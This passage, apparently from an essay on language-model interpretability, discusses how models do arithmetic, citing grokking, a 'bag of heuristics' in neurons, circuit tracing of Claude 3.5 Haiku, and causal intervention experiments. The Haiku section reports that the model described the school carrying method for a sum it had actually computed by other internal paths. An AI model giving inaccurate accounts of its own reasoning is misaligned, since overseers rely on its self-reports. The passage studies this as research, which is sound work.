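Millière and Rathkopf note that the network first memorised its training sums and then developed the general procedure. The memorised answers interfered with the procedure, so the network continued to do badly on new sums until later training removed those answers. During that period, the network had the competence but performed poorly, which is what defenders of larger models claim about some of those models' failures. In this case there is evidence for the claim, because the researchers could identify the procedure.

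Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic less elegantly. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined several open-weight models and found many separate neurons, each tied to a simple pattern, rather than a general method or a store of memorised sums. One neuron might raise the probability of every answer between 150 and 180 when the result falls in that range, and another might respond to a particular last digit. Together the neurons usually favour the right answer, though none determines it alone. Switching off the neurons for one pattern caused the most errors on sums that fit that pattern. The researchers called this a bag of heuristics. A model that adds in this way could do very well in base 10 and poorly in base 9, as GPT-4 did, but nobody has looked inside GPT-4 to see whether it adds this way.

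Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in 2025 about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. It combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do it from practice at predicting sums. If so, a model can learn to define a concept separately from learning to use it, which helps explain why it can give a correct definition and still misuse the concept.

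The same team found a computation more directly related to background. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", although the sentence never mentioned Texas. When the researchers replaced the internal activity representing Texas with activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model had supplied an unstated fact and used it. The model also used a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin" alongside this general route.

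The replacement matters because finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. In an example from Millière and Buckner, researchers could read from a model's activity whether a subject was singular or plural, but this showed only a correlation. When they erased that information, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so the model had been using it.

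Such experiments also have limits. Lindsey's team got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A procedure found on some prompts may be inactive on others, and failing to find a procedure does not prove that it is absent. Millière and Rathkopf add that a method does not have to resemble the human one to count as competence. They call the opposite assumption mechanistic chauvinism and propose asking instead how general and flexible the method is.

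Researchers know what a general method for arithmetic would look like, so they can search for it inside a model. Nobody can write down a general method for noticing that a car has to come along or that a child already owns a kite, and Dreyfus thought that people have no such method. If he was right, finding many narrow, overlapping heuristics inside a model would not show that it lacks what people have. To find out how many situations the heuristics cover, researchers would still have to give the model new questions and compare its answers with people's.
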